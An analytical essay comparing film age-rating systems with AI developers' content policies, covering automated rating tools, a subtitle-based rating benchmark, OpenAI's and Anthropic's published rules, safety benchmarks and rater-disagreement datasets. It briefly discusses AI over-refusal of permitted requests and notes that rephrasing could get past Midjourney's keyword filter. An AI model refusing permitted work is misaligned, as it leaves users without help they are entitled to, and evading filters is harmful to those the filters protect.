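At the end of May 2025, the BBFC (2025) announced a pilot of another tool, CLEARD. An expert watches a film or programme once and records what it contains, and CLEARD uses the record to produce ratings for several countries. The ratings are only for streaming and other online video. In countries that require official approval, CLEARD's ratings are unavailable until the authorities agree. In June, the BBFC (2025) announced that the FSK, the German film industry's rating body, was seeking such approval.

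One viewing is shared across countries mostly because of cost. The University of Bath, a partner in the BBFC's earlier AI work, judged that having a person watch everything in full in every country would be financially and logistically unworkable.

The BBFC's *Sleek, Smart & Streamlined* (2023), a set of slides about what seems to be an earlier version of CLEARD, shows an example record. Each entry has a time and a description, such as "mild violence" for a punch or "very mild threat" for a chase on foot. The work in the example gets 12 in Britain, 16 in Germany, M in New Zealand and TP, meaning suitable for everyone, in France.

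Keeping the record separate from the ratings makes errors easier to trace. If French parents complain about a film rated TP, an auditor can look up the scene that upset them. If the scene isn't in the record, the expert missed it, and the other countries' ratings may be too low as well. Someone can add the scene and recalculate all four ratings. If the record describes the scene correctly, the fault is in the French criteria. The auditor can change those criteria and recalculate the French rating of every film in the catalogue without anyone rewatching the films. A model that rates the video directly leaves the auditor no such record to check.

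One drawback of the arrangement is that a mistake in the record affects every country's rating. If four boards each watched a film and each had an independent 5% chance of overlooking its worst scene, they would almost never all overlook it. With a single viewing that has the same 5% chance of error, all four ratings would be wrong 5% of the time. The average number of wrong ratings would be the same, but nobody could spot the error by comparing the countries' ratings.

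Errors are also harder to trace if machine learning produced the criteria. In slides from 2023, the BBFC described software that learned how content issues correlate with ratings in each country and built up a list of rules. A regulator can check such a list if the rules are readable. The slides also describe a confidence score for each rating. A board could use these scores to choose which titles a person should review, provided that ratings with low scores are wrong more often.

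The BBFC calls CLEARD's ratings accurate, and Dreamix, a software company that worked on the BBFC's technology for rating content in over 100 countries, claims the technology is as accurate as the local authorities. Neither gives a figure. Dreamix reports that the BBFC checked the prototype on new data, but a supplier's description of a good result is weaker evidence than the result itself. The claim of equal accuracy would be hard to test anyway, because few boards publish how consistent their own ratings are.

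Netflix has used a similar method in Britain since 2020. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix adds BBFC rating to all UK content*, Netflix staff watched the entire catalogue and tagged the sex, violence and bad language, and an algorithm developed with the BBFC turned the tags into ratings. This is the reverse of the HBO Max project, in which software looked for the issues and people chose the rating.

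Prime Video moved to self-rating in July 2025 after a year's pilot, and the BBFC audits its decisions. The BBFC also plans to let HBO Max rate its own future releases. The BBFC's annual announcement reports that 96% of parents find the ratings on Netflix helpful, but not how often its audits disagreed with a rating, which would be the most useful result. In Australia, Netflix uses a government-approved rating tool, so a mistaken rating has full legal standing until the Classification Board replaces it.

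### Predicting ratings from subtitles

*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) tested how well language models predict ratings without any human record. It used the subtitles of 1,012 films, all rated in the same ten countries. Nine models received a film's subtitles, but not its title, cast or year, and predicted its rating in each country. The reported percentages suggest that the models were scored on about 200 of the films.

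The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the exact rating 78% of the time, averaged over the ten countries and six subtitle languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 65%, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, 34%. How good these scores are depends on how often one would be right by always choosing a country's most common rating:

| | Always choosing the most common rating | A leading model |
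|---|---|---|
| France | 72% | 74% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Brazil | 31% | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| United States | 49% | 91% (best model) |

In France, eight of the nine models did worse than this simple strategy. The ninth, Gemini, beat it by two points, which could easily be chance with so few films. When the models got a French rating wrong, they were too strict 95% of the time. Leenders and Eliashberg had also found French ratings the most lenient. The models seem to have applied a stricter, more international standard even though the task was to predict the French one.

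The American result is remarkable because the models were given no images. CARA's rule on sexual expletives may help, since subtitles show how often characters use them. But the models may also have identified the films and reproduced ratings from their training data.

Nayeem and colleagues checked whether models were recognizing films in other tasks too. They gave five models only the titles and years of 50 films and asked for a plot summary, a fuller synopsis, the film's message and its genres. The written answers were almost as good as those based on subtitles, and every model named the genres better than it did with subtitles. In a second test, they swapped the names of two main characters throughout the subtitles of 20 films. All five models' scores fell, though only the falls for Sol and Gemini were clearly larger than chance would explain.

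These tests didn't include age ratings, but a well-known film's rating is probably no harder to remember than its plot. Remembered ratings wouldn't help a board, which has to rate films that nobody has rated before. A fairer test would use films released after the models' training ended.

The models had to list the subtitle lines that contained each kind of bad language, and they were much better at finding strong swear words than milder ones. Nayeem and colleagues scored them with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the right lines and lists few wrong ones. Sol scored 99.6% for strong profanity but 39.7% for mild obscenity, and Gemini scored 99.1% and 52.0%. Software could therefore reliably count expletives for CARA's rule, but a person would still have to decide whether a particular use was sexual. Because the models list the lines, someone can also check the count in a minute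 or two.

Two models can be about equally accurate and still make opposite mistakes. Nayeem and colleagues also asked for the minimum age recommended by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents:

| | Within one year | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 48% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81% | 15% | 51% |

Gemini and Sol differ little in overall accuracy, but a parent who relied on Gemini would more often get an age below the recommended one, while a parent who relied on Sol would more often get one above it.

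Some predictions also changed with the language of the subtitles. Sol matched 67% of national ratings when given English subtitles and 62% when given Persian subtitles for the same films. Running a film through the model in several languages and checking whether the predicted rating changes could therefore be a simple test of reliability that doesn't require knowing the right rating.

### Predicting ratings from video

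Subtitles leave out silent events, such as a wordless stabbing. Neogi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction*, used only the picture. They collected 323 clips, each 11 to 25 seconds long, and trained a small model to sort them into the American ratings from G to R. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four nearly equal groups. An older system by Shafaei and colleagues, which used scripts, reached an F1 of 78%, but the two scores come from different material.

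The 88% figure has a margin of error of around seven points because only a quarter of the clips, about 80, were available for testing. It is also the highest score from 27 combinations of model and training method, and the highest of 27 scores is usually somewhat inflated by luck.

A more basic problem is that CARA rates whole films rather than clips. Most 20-second stretches of an R-rated drama would be acceptable in a PG film. A model given only the picture also can't detect a second spoken expletive, which may be the only reason a film is rated R. Neogi and colleagues present their model as good at fine distinctions, such as PG-13 versus R, but the scores they highlight are averages over all four ratings.

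### Learning from old ratings

A model trained to reproduce a board's past ratings also learns the board's mistakes. If 7% of those ratings are wrong, as in NICAM's 2018 checks of cinema films, a model that rated every film correctly would match only 93% of them and score lower than a model that repeated every mistake and matched 100%.

Consistent bias does more damage in training than random mistakes, because it has a pattern that a model can learn. If Australian raters do treat same-sex scenes as stronger, as the consultants reported, a model trained on their ratings would probably do the same. CLEARD's separate record wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since an expert with the same bias could record a kiss between two men as "moderate" and an identical kiss between a man and a woman as "mild".

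Training on old ratings also mixes standards from different periods. If a board once gave an R to films that scored above 5 for violence and now does so only above 7, training data from both periods will contain contradictory ratings for films that score 6. The model may learn a limit between the two, which the board never used. Training only on recent ratings avoids this, but then the model learns the looser limit whether or not parents accept it.

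Even a deliberate change in a board's standards can look like an error. A model trained on the BBFC's ratings up to 2023 would probably have given *Bob Marley: One Love* a 15 instead of the 12A it got under the board's new approach to cannabis. The BBFC's slides describe a way for regulators to edit a country's rules by hand as attitudes change. That should work for changes a board has decided on, but not for drift that nobody has noticed.

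A model that never changes could help detect drift. Researchers could train one on CARA's ratings from the 1990s and run it on current films. Unlike a human rater, it wouldn't get used to violence over the years. If it gave an R to many films that CARA now rates PG-13, this would be some evidence that the limit for PG-13 had moved. Modern special effects might make its ratings less reliable, though, and it would have to be accurate near the border between the two ratings.

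### Why the borders matter most

A tool can be accurate overall and still fail completely on films at the border between two ratings. Suppose that, of 100 films, 80 have a clear rating and 20 could go either way between two ratings. A tool that rates the 80 correctly and guesses at random between the two ratings for the other 20 will be right about 90% of the time, but it will be no help on the films for which the board most needs good judgment.

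Measures that give credit for near misses can make this worse. The score designed for the BBFC's prototype penalised a prediction less if it was close to the officers' decision. This makes sense for catching absurd errors, such as giving a U to a film that should be an 18. But giving a PG-13 to a film that should be an R is an error of only one category, and it lets a 14-year-old see the film without an adult. Developers should therefore report, for each category boundary, how many films their tool rates too leniently and how many too strictly. The classifiers that enforce AI developers' content policies need the same scrutiny near their thresholds.

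People disagree about borderline films too, so it would be unfair to expect software to match one panel every time. A board could have two panels rate the same borderline films independently and compare the tool's ratings with both. If the second panel matched the first on 70% of the films and the tool did so on 69%, the tool would predict the first panel's ratings about as well as another group of trained raters. If the tool matched only 50%, the board would have good reason to have people rate borderline films, however well the tool did on the rest of the catalogue.

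## How do AI developers define offensive output, and how far do people agree about it?

Vague wording in a chatbot's content policy can be worse for users than vague wording in a ratings board's criteria. A film on the border between two ratings still reaches cinemas with one of them, but a chatbot may not answer a borderline request at all.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has relied on a shorter list of things users may not create. All three forbid some things outright, but they differ greatly in how much they leave to judgment.

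### OpenAI's rules and who can relax them

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its policy, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026: faithfulness to what people intend, minimizing harm, honesty, support for people's own choices, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what each value means. Minimizing harm, for example, includes respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for foreseeable consequences. That description doesn't specify how much blood a horror story may contain, so a model also needs more specific rules.

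In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found that the update left the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. He considered the old and new versions similar in practice. The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is therefore still a reasonable guide to its approach to sex, violence and hate, although the update adjusted some defaults.

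That version gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can relax it:

| Content | Who can relax the rule | Contexts in which the content is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Nobody | Non-graphic education and personal accounts of abuse |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Nobody | Critical, analytical or educational |
| Praise for violent extremism | Nobody | None, though factual or critical discussion is allowed |
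| Erotica and extreme gore | OpenAI | Science, history, news, art and "other contexts" |
| Gratuitous abuse of a person | Developer or user, explicitly | When someone asks for it, as in a comic "roast" |
| Swearing | Developer or user, even by implication | When it suits the request |

The Model Spec's priorities are almost the reverse of CARA's. CARA has its most definite rule for sexual expletives and none for racial slurs. Under the Model Spec, nobody can switch off the rule against slurs, but a user permits swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. The difference makes sense given who might object. CARA warns parents about words their children may hear. A chatbot user who asked for a pirate is unlikely to take offence at his language, but a slur insults people who never agreed to the conversation.

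The Spec leaves the most to judgment on erotica and gore. It doesn't define how much gore is "extreme", and it allows such material in art and in other contexts "where sensitive content is appropriate", which is nearly circular. Erotic fiction is also a form of art, so a broad reading of the exception could allow most of what the rule restricts.

The Spec applies the same rule to text, sound and images, with no separate threshold for pictures. Australia's film guidelines, by contrast, recognise that talking about something generally has less impact than showing it. A sentence about a severed hand may be acceptable where a realistic image of one is not, but the Spec leaves that distinction to the model.

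Suppose a novelist asks for a scene set in the 1850s in which a landowner stabs a farm worker and shouts a racial slur. The stabbing should cause no difficulty, because it involves only a little blood and has an artistic purpose. The slur is harder to judge. The Spec's rule on hate allows hateful content "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the answer doesn't endorse it, but unlike the rule on gore, it doesn't mention art. A novel that condemns the landowner is arguably critical, so one model could reasonably print the word, while another could write only that he shouted a slur.

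### Do the examples help?

The Spec also contains sample requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers, some of which show where a boundary lies better than a definition would. For example, when a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the right answer is a sensual story without explicit detail, rather than a refusal, which would be too strict, or an explicit story, which would be too lenient.

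Another pair of examples differs in a single detail, so a reader can tell which words change the expected response. A user wants an advertisement for a "fun and active" roommate in Brooklyn, with "no white people" in one version and "no parents" in the other. The model should leave out the racial exclusion but write the advertisement that excludes parents. A film board rarely finds two real scenes that match so closely.

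Several examples treat it as a mistake for a model to refuse a request that its policy permits (over-refusal), such as a request to explain sexual intercourse in medical terms, to criticise "conversion therapy" or to tease a balding professor who asks to be teased. This is a useful protection for users, and film boards offer less of it. At CARA, only a producer or distributor can appeal against a rating that is too strict, so a teenager kept out of a film cannot appeal.

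But most of these examples are easy to decide. Few people would need guidance on whether to write a recruitment pamphlet for ISIS. Mowshowitz similarly argues that many of the new examples in the 2026 version are overdetermined, meaning that several reasons support the same answer. They therefore don't teach a reader, or a model, what to do when two principles conflict. The BBFC's explanation of why *The Color Purple* got a 12A is more useful here, because many people might have expected the film to be a 15.

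The published rules aren't complete either. OpenAI said an earlier release was "intended to be comprehensive" about the reasons for refusing requests, but it warns in the 2025 text that the public version may not include every detail, and it refers to more detailed policies. An outsider who receives a surprising refusal may therefore be unable to tell whether the model broke the published rule or followed an unpublished one.

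*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The company has also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. This open invitation is less informative than the BBFC's surveys of film viewers, because its respondents are self-selected. Visitors to the BBFC's website, who were also self-selected, gave very different answers from ordinary viewers.

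### One tier for teenagers

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat "teens like teens", and set clear expectations. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualised roleplay, graphic content, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

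In August 2026 the company turned these principles into a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users go into the teenage version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18. Under the updated rules, which go beyond sexual content, the chatbot shouldn't use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Film boards don't need a rule like the last one, because a character on screen can't form a relationship with a particular viewer.

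The teenage version has one tier for an age range that most boards divide. The BBFC has a boundary at 15, and Kijkwijzer has boundaries at 14 and 16. A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old differ a great deal in what frightens them and what they already know about sex, so a policy that suits the younger one will probably frustrate the older one. The model could adapt its answers to the age a user mentions, but then the standard for a 17-year-old would depend on the model's judgment rather than on a published age category.

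In 2025 OpenAI also planned to use the teenage rules whenever it was unsure of a user's age, and to let adults prove their age. Suppose the system cannot determine the ages of 150 users, of whom 50 are teenagers. Applying the teenage rules to all of them protects the 50 teenagers, but the 100 adults must either prove their age or accept answers meant for teenagers. That may well be worthwhile, but the number of adults affected depends on how often the system cannot determine a user's age.

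OpenAI's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, include test results for teenage users on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Yet *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. OpenAI measures its models against its own rules for teenagers, but an outside group can also object to those rules, so a model could follow them perfectly and still fail the outside test.

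### Why adults still can't have erotica

The BBFC works on the principle that adults should generally be free to choose their own entertainment, but ChatGPT has no equivalent principle for sexual content. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec noted that many users and developers had wanted a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first version in May 2024, and that the company was exploring how to offer one.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced ChatGPT's erotic mode in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected. Concern about the company's reputation was one of the reasons, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The plan still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's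 *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Rating boards restrict content because of harm, offence or suitability. OpenAI also does so to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, a goal listed in the 2025 Spec. An explicit story about two adults might harm nobody and please the person who asked for it, but still embarrass the company that produced it. Film studios care about their reputations too, but they don't need CARA to protect them. A developer both sets the standard and produces the work, so a survey showing that adults accept erotica wouldn't determine whether the company wants to write it.

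### Anthropic and Midjourney

Anthropic relies more heavily on standards. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on that character. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to read and aimed for precision rather than accessibility. It applies to the general-access models, but some specialised models don't fully fit it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

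The constitution sets a few absolute limits, including one on child sexual abuse material. In other cases, Claude has to weigh competing considerations. If somebody asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, for example, Claude should balance the value of creative work against the chance that the details could help a criminal. It should also imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall.

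This exercise makes an answer similar to an age rating, because one decision has to suit a whole audience. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the stabbing scene. Nearly all want a story, and the rare person who wants to hurt somebody learns nothing useful from it, so the model should write it. If they instead ask for a story that includes a working recipe for a poison, the harm one dangerous reader could do might outweigh the disappointment of the other 999. The method depends on how well the model can infer who is asking, whereas a film board can learn about its audience from ticket sales and surveys.

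Anthropic also has a usage policy, which binds customers rather than describing the model's character. On sex, the version that took effect in September 2025 is much closer to a rule than the constitution is on most subjects. It prohibits sexually explicit content and lists what that includes, such as depictions of sex acts, fetish content and erotic chats, so a customer can tell that an erotic chatbot is prohibited. A horror writer can't be as certain from the constitution about what gore is allowed.

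Midjourney, which makes images from written descriptions, has used more specific rules. Its community guidelines have banned adult content and gore, and listed examples of gore, including severed limbs, mutilated bodies, blood and violence such as shooting somebody. Taken literally, the list would exclude a picture of the landowner with blood on his sleeve, which all four film systems would probably allow a 13-year-old to see. The guidelines also asked users to avoid shocking or disturbing images, which still required judgment.

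Midjourney once enforced its policy partly by blocking requests that contained certain terms for the human reproductive system, according to *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023). Typing "cervix" produced no image, although a medical student is more likely to use the word than someone who wants pornography. The company had dropped this approach by October 2023. Anyone could easily check the filter by typing a word and seeing what happened. But it tested the request rather than the picture, so a user who described a naked body in other words might have got past it.

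Gahntz suggests that developers could report how often they reject requests and why. These figures would be a good start, but a high rejection rate could mean that the filter is too strict or that many people are asking for forbidden images. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of the rejected requests and judge whether the policy allowed them.

### A shared test

Different policies make it hard to compare developers. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released a common test called AILuminate in December 2024. Its first version has twelve hazard categories:

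- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, defamation and privacy
- hate, sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts meant to draw out bad answers. Evaluator models then check whether each answer breaks the test's written standard. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how often its answers break that standard.

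Most of the categories concern danger to people or violations of their rights. They treat violence as crime, so an answer fails if it helps or encourages someone to commit a violent crime. The torture scene that a chatbot gave a 15-year-old, in the earlier example, has no obvious category because it doesn't help anyone commit torture. The grade therefore shouldn't be read as an age rating, since a chatbot could earn an excellent one and still write scenes that every film board would restrict to adults.

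AILuminate's first version also doesn't penalise over-refusal, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would get the best grade. This is a reasonable way to measure one kind of failure, but a developer who trained a model only to improve its grade would have no reason to keep it useful. The benchmark needs a second test of acceptable requests on the same subjects, such as a historian's question about lynching or a novelist's request for a murder scene.

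Developers can also use the same list of categories but apply it differently. Two developers can both have a category called "hate" and disagree about whether a villain may use a slur. PEGI and the ESRB both had descriptors for sex, but applied them to quite different games.

### Changing the policy without retraining

To build a traditional policy classifier, developers collect thousands of texts, ask people to label each one as allowed or forbidden, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model is never given the policy itself, so it learns the standard only from the examples. If the developer changes its policy on cannabis, as the BBFC did, people have to relabel the affected examples and train the classifier again.

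A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy as input, along with the text it has to judge. OpenAI released one, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. The developer supplies the policy in ordinary language, and the model works through how it applies before returning a decision. The developer can read the model's reasoning and can change the policy without retraining the model.

Three short policies for the stabbing scene show how much depends on the wording:

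| Policy | Decision on the original scene | Decision if the camera lingers on the wound |
|---|---|---|
| Block any depiction of blood | Block | Block |
| Block violence that dwells on injury | Allow | Block |
| Block violence that most parents would find unsuitable at 13 | Probably allow | Probably block |

These decisions are what a careful reader would expect, not test results. The first policy is a rule, and a classifier should apply it almost without error. The second resembles the BBFC's guidelines and requires the classifier to judge what counts as "dwells". The third, like CARA's standard, depends on what parents think, but the policy contains no information about that. The classifier has to rely on whatever it learned about parents during training, so the developer has in effect let the model set the standard.

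Rewording a policy can also change a classifier's decisions when the developer didn't mean to change the standard. "Dwells on injury" and "shows injury at length" mean nearly the same thing, but a classifier may judge some scenes differently depending on which phrase is used. A developer can test for this by having the classifier judge the same 1,000 texts under both wordings. If the decisions differ on 80 of them, the classifier is responding to the phrasing as well as the standard, and those 80 texts are good candidates for human review. Film raters presumably have the same weakness, but no board could measure it by having its raters watch 1,000 films twice.

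When the developer deliberately changes the policy, the old test labels become unreliable. Suppose the new wording should reverse the decision on 50 of those 1,000 texts. A classifier that applied the new policy perfectly would score 95% against the old labels, while one that ignored the change could score 100%. Someone has to relabel the test before it can measure how well a classifier applies the new policy.

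OpenAI acknowledged that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its classifier, and that reasoning about every text takes more time and computing power. The model's written explanation may also cite the right paragraph when something else, such as a single alarming word, determined the decision. Changing that word and running the text again is a better check than reading the explanation.

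### Many raters for one answer

For any classifier, somebody has to decide what the correct answers are. Developers have usually asked a few people to judge each item and kept the majority's view. Researchers at Google asked far more people and showed that the usual method misses most of what a larger group could reveal.

The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, contains conversations between people and a chatbot, many of them about provocative subjects. In one part, 123 American raters, balanced by gender and across five racial or ethnic groups, each judged all 350 conversations. In the other part, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each conversation.

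NICAM's yearly test uses a single title, but DICES covers hundreds of conversations, so researchers can compare topics and groups of raters. DICES also keeps each rater's answer, along with that person's background, rather than treating disagreement as an error.

The dataset measures more than offence. The raters answered questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and political bias, so a person could call an answer unsafe because it was false rather than insulting. Two raters could also call the same answer unsafe for entirely different reasons. The separate questions help distinguish these reasons, but the overall verdict combines them, as some film ratings do.

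In D3CODE, a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues, more than 4,000 people in 21 countries across eight regions judged the offensiveness of over 4,500 sentences. They also answered questions about their moral values, such as how important care, loyalty, authority and purity are to them. Davani and colleagues found that judgments differed substantially between regions, and that the raters' moral values helped to explain these differences.

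This result suggests that country is partly a stand-in for people's values. If people who care strongly about purity object to a sentence wherever they live, a separate standard for each country will be wrong for many of the people in it. Leenders and Eliashberg couldn't have found this from film ratings because they had only one set of scores for each country, whereas D3CODE measured each person's values.

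But the sentences in D3CODE were comments that people had posted online, not AI output. A reader may react differently to the same insult from a stranger and from a company's chatbot. Also, only a handful of people from each region judged each sentence. The data can therefore show that people in one region are generally stricter than people in another, but not reliably how people in either region would judge a particular sentence.

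In 2025 Rastogi and colleagues published DIVE, a dataset of safety judgments about images that AI models made from 1,000 prompts. They recruited raters by combinations of demographic background, so they could compare, for example, younger and older women of the same ethnicity. The groups differed significantly in how harmful they found the images. The size of the differences depended on the kind of content, so averaging across all topics would have hidden some of them.

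Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbots' answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. When the researchers trained models on different groups' ratings, the models behaved differently, so the choice of raters affects what users read.

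### What a majority hides

Suppose 100 people judge whether each of four answers is offensive:

| Answer | People who object | Majority label | Blocked if more than 30% object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | Offensive | Yes |
| B | 52 | Offensive | Yes |
| C | 42 | Acceptable | Yes |
| D | 3 | Acceptable | No |

Majority voting gives B the same label as A, and C the same label as D, although B and C are much closer to each other than B is to A or C is to D. A classifier trained on these labels learns that B is as clearly offensive as A. The labels also omit the fact that C upsets two people in five.

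With few raters, the result depends partly on chance, as it does on CARA's small panels. If 40% of people would object to an answer, a majority of 123 randomly chosen raters, the number used in part of DICES, would label it offensive only about 1% of the time, compared with about 32% for a panel of five. More raters make the majority's view much easier to establish, but 40% of people would still object to the answer.

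The minority may also have a particular reason to object. Suppose answer C is a joke about a religious group, and 20 of the 100 raters belong to that group. If 18 of them and 24 of the other 80 object, the total is 42 and the joke passes, even though 90% of the raters it mocks find it offensive.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

One alternative is to keep the whole distribution. Instead of training a classifier to answer "acceptable" for C, a developer can train it to predict that 42% of people will object. Training usually minimises a penalty of this form, where q is the share of raters who object and p is the classifier's prediction:

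penalty = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

The penalty is lowest when p equals q. With majority labels, q is always 0 or 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty. Training on the distribution of labels should instead teach it to give intermediate probabilities where people are divided. The developer can then set different thresholds for different age tiers, for example blocking an answer for teenagers if 30% object and for adults only if more than half do.

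Ali and colleagues found that keeping raters' disagreement reduced toxicity in their models about 53% more than majority voting did. This is encouraging, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent people better, since a model that refused every awkward request would also produce little toxicity. A more convincing test would be how well each method predicts the judgments of people whose ratings it hasn't used.

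One objection to using distributions of ratings is the cost, since 100 raters cost twenty times as much as five. Careless ratings can also be mistaken for disagreement. If one rater in ten picks at random between objecting and not objecting, about 5% of raters will object to a response that nobody minds. Finally, someone has to choose how many objections are enough to block a response. With a threshold of 30%, one-third of raters can block what everyone else can read, while a threshold of 50% is the same as a majority vote.

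A developer could instead report the results by group. This would reveal the 90% hidden in answer C and show whether a model's standard matches one group's taste much better than another's. It is probably the most useful method for finding problems, because it doesn't commit the developer to any particular solution.

Comparing groups of raters requires large samples. In the part of DICES with 123 raters, five equal groups would have about 25 people each, and a group that split evenly on one conversation would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Testing many conversations also produces false alarms. If two groups held identical views, comparing them on 350 conversations by the usual 5% test would still produce an average of 17 or 18 statistically significant differences by chance. A developer should therefore look for patterns across many conversations rather than base a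 policy on one.

Grouping raters can mislead readers even when the samples are large. A report that "Indian raters" accept a joke may hide a sharp division between religions, ages or political parties, and D3CODE's results on moral values suggest that such divisions matter. The study's designers decide which groups appear in its results. People may also reasonably object to telling a company their ethnicity and religion so that it can adjust a chatbot.

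The remaining option is to choose explicitly whose judgment counts. In 2022 Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", in which a developer specifies the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how the jurors would vote. When potential users chose their own juries to judge whether comments were toxic, the juries changed 14% of the decisions.

The effect is easy to calculate for the religious joke. If w is the share of jurors from the group it mocks, the expected share of objections is:

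objections = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w)

When the group makes up 20% of the jury, as it did among the original raters, 42% of jurors object. Once its share passes a third, most jurors object. A developer who sets that share can therefore decide the outcome, and may be tempted to keep adjusting the jury until it approves what the company already wanted to allow.

One argument for giving more weight to the targets of an insult is that they bear most of the harm. The BBFC did something similar when it recruited extra people from minority groups for its study of discrimination. But under the same principle, a religious group could decide whether a chatbot may mock its beliefs, and a political party could decide what counts as an unfair joke about its leader. Members of the targeted group also disagree with each other. If the developer treats the views of 18 out of 20 members as the view of the group,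 it ignores the two who laughed at the joke.

Majority voting also makes this choice, because it sets w to the group's share of whoever happened to sign up as raters. Few developers tell users what that share was. CARA deliberately decided that parents' opinions should count, and it published the decision. Non-parents may think this unfair, but they know whose standard CARA uses.

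## Where does the comparison between a rated film and a generative model fail?

In October 2025, Meta announced that CARA's parental standard, trademarked as PG-13, would guide what teenagers see on Instagram and what its AI tells them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Instagram Says It's Limiting Teens to PG-13 Content*, Meta said its AIs should not give responses that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie".

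Meta hadn't contacted the Motion Picture Association, which owns the PG-13 trademark. The association objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later, demanding that Meta "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The two sides settled in March 2026. Meta agreed to refer to PG-13 much less often and to add a disclaimer stating that the association doesn't rate anything on Instagram or endorse the settings (Motion Picture Association, 2026, *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts*).

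### The name and the method

Part of the dispute was about the trademark. Parents who saw "PG-13" might think that CARA had approved the content, and blame CARA when something unpleasant got through. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) quotes the association's lawyer, who feared that dissatisfaction with Meta's system would make people "question the integrity" of film ratings. Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's approval. It also argued that it could lawfully use the name to refer to a standard parents already know, which lawyers call nominative fair use. The settlement meant no court had to decide. The disclaimer deals with the trademark complaint fairly well, at least for parents who read it.

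The association also argued that Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be" guided by PG-13, according to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*. It said that ratings come from independent parents who watch an entire film and judge it in context, while Meta doesn't follow that process and seems to rely heavily on AI. The settlement didn't resolve this claim, and Meta kept its policies.

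PG-13 is the name of a procedure, as the claim assumes, but also a set of criteria meant to reflect what most American parents think. Another procedure could in principle reach the same results, and asking parents would show whether it does. Meta has done some of this. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), parents have rated more than 15 million pieces of content. In an April survey about Facebook, most parents considered fewer than 2% of the posts recommended to teenagers inappropriate.

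That result is less reassuring than it sounds. A post counts as inappropriate only if most parents object, so one that 45% would hide counts as acceptable. A teenager who sees 300 posts a day could also see several that most parents would reject. The survey covered posts, so it can't show whether parents would accept what Meta's AI tells their children.

Meta also had to change the criteria. CARA's limit of one sexual expletive assumes a film of roughly two hours. In that time a teenager can watch 480 clips of 15 seconds each, so a limit of one per clip would allow 480 expletives. Jacobs and Holtermann report that Meta decided to leave up clips with sexual expletives but avoid recommending them. It also avoids recommending risky stunts because teenagers may copy an amateur, although a PG-13 film can show Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff. Both decisions seem sensible, but they depart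 from PG-13. The association was therefore right that Meta's standard isn't PG-13, though the changed criteria are a better reason than the missing panel of parents.

### Nobody can see all of it

CARA's raters see the whole film, and every cinema then shows that film. Nobody can read everything a chatbot will write before people use it.

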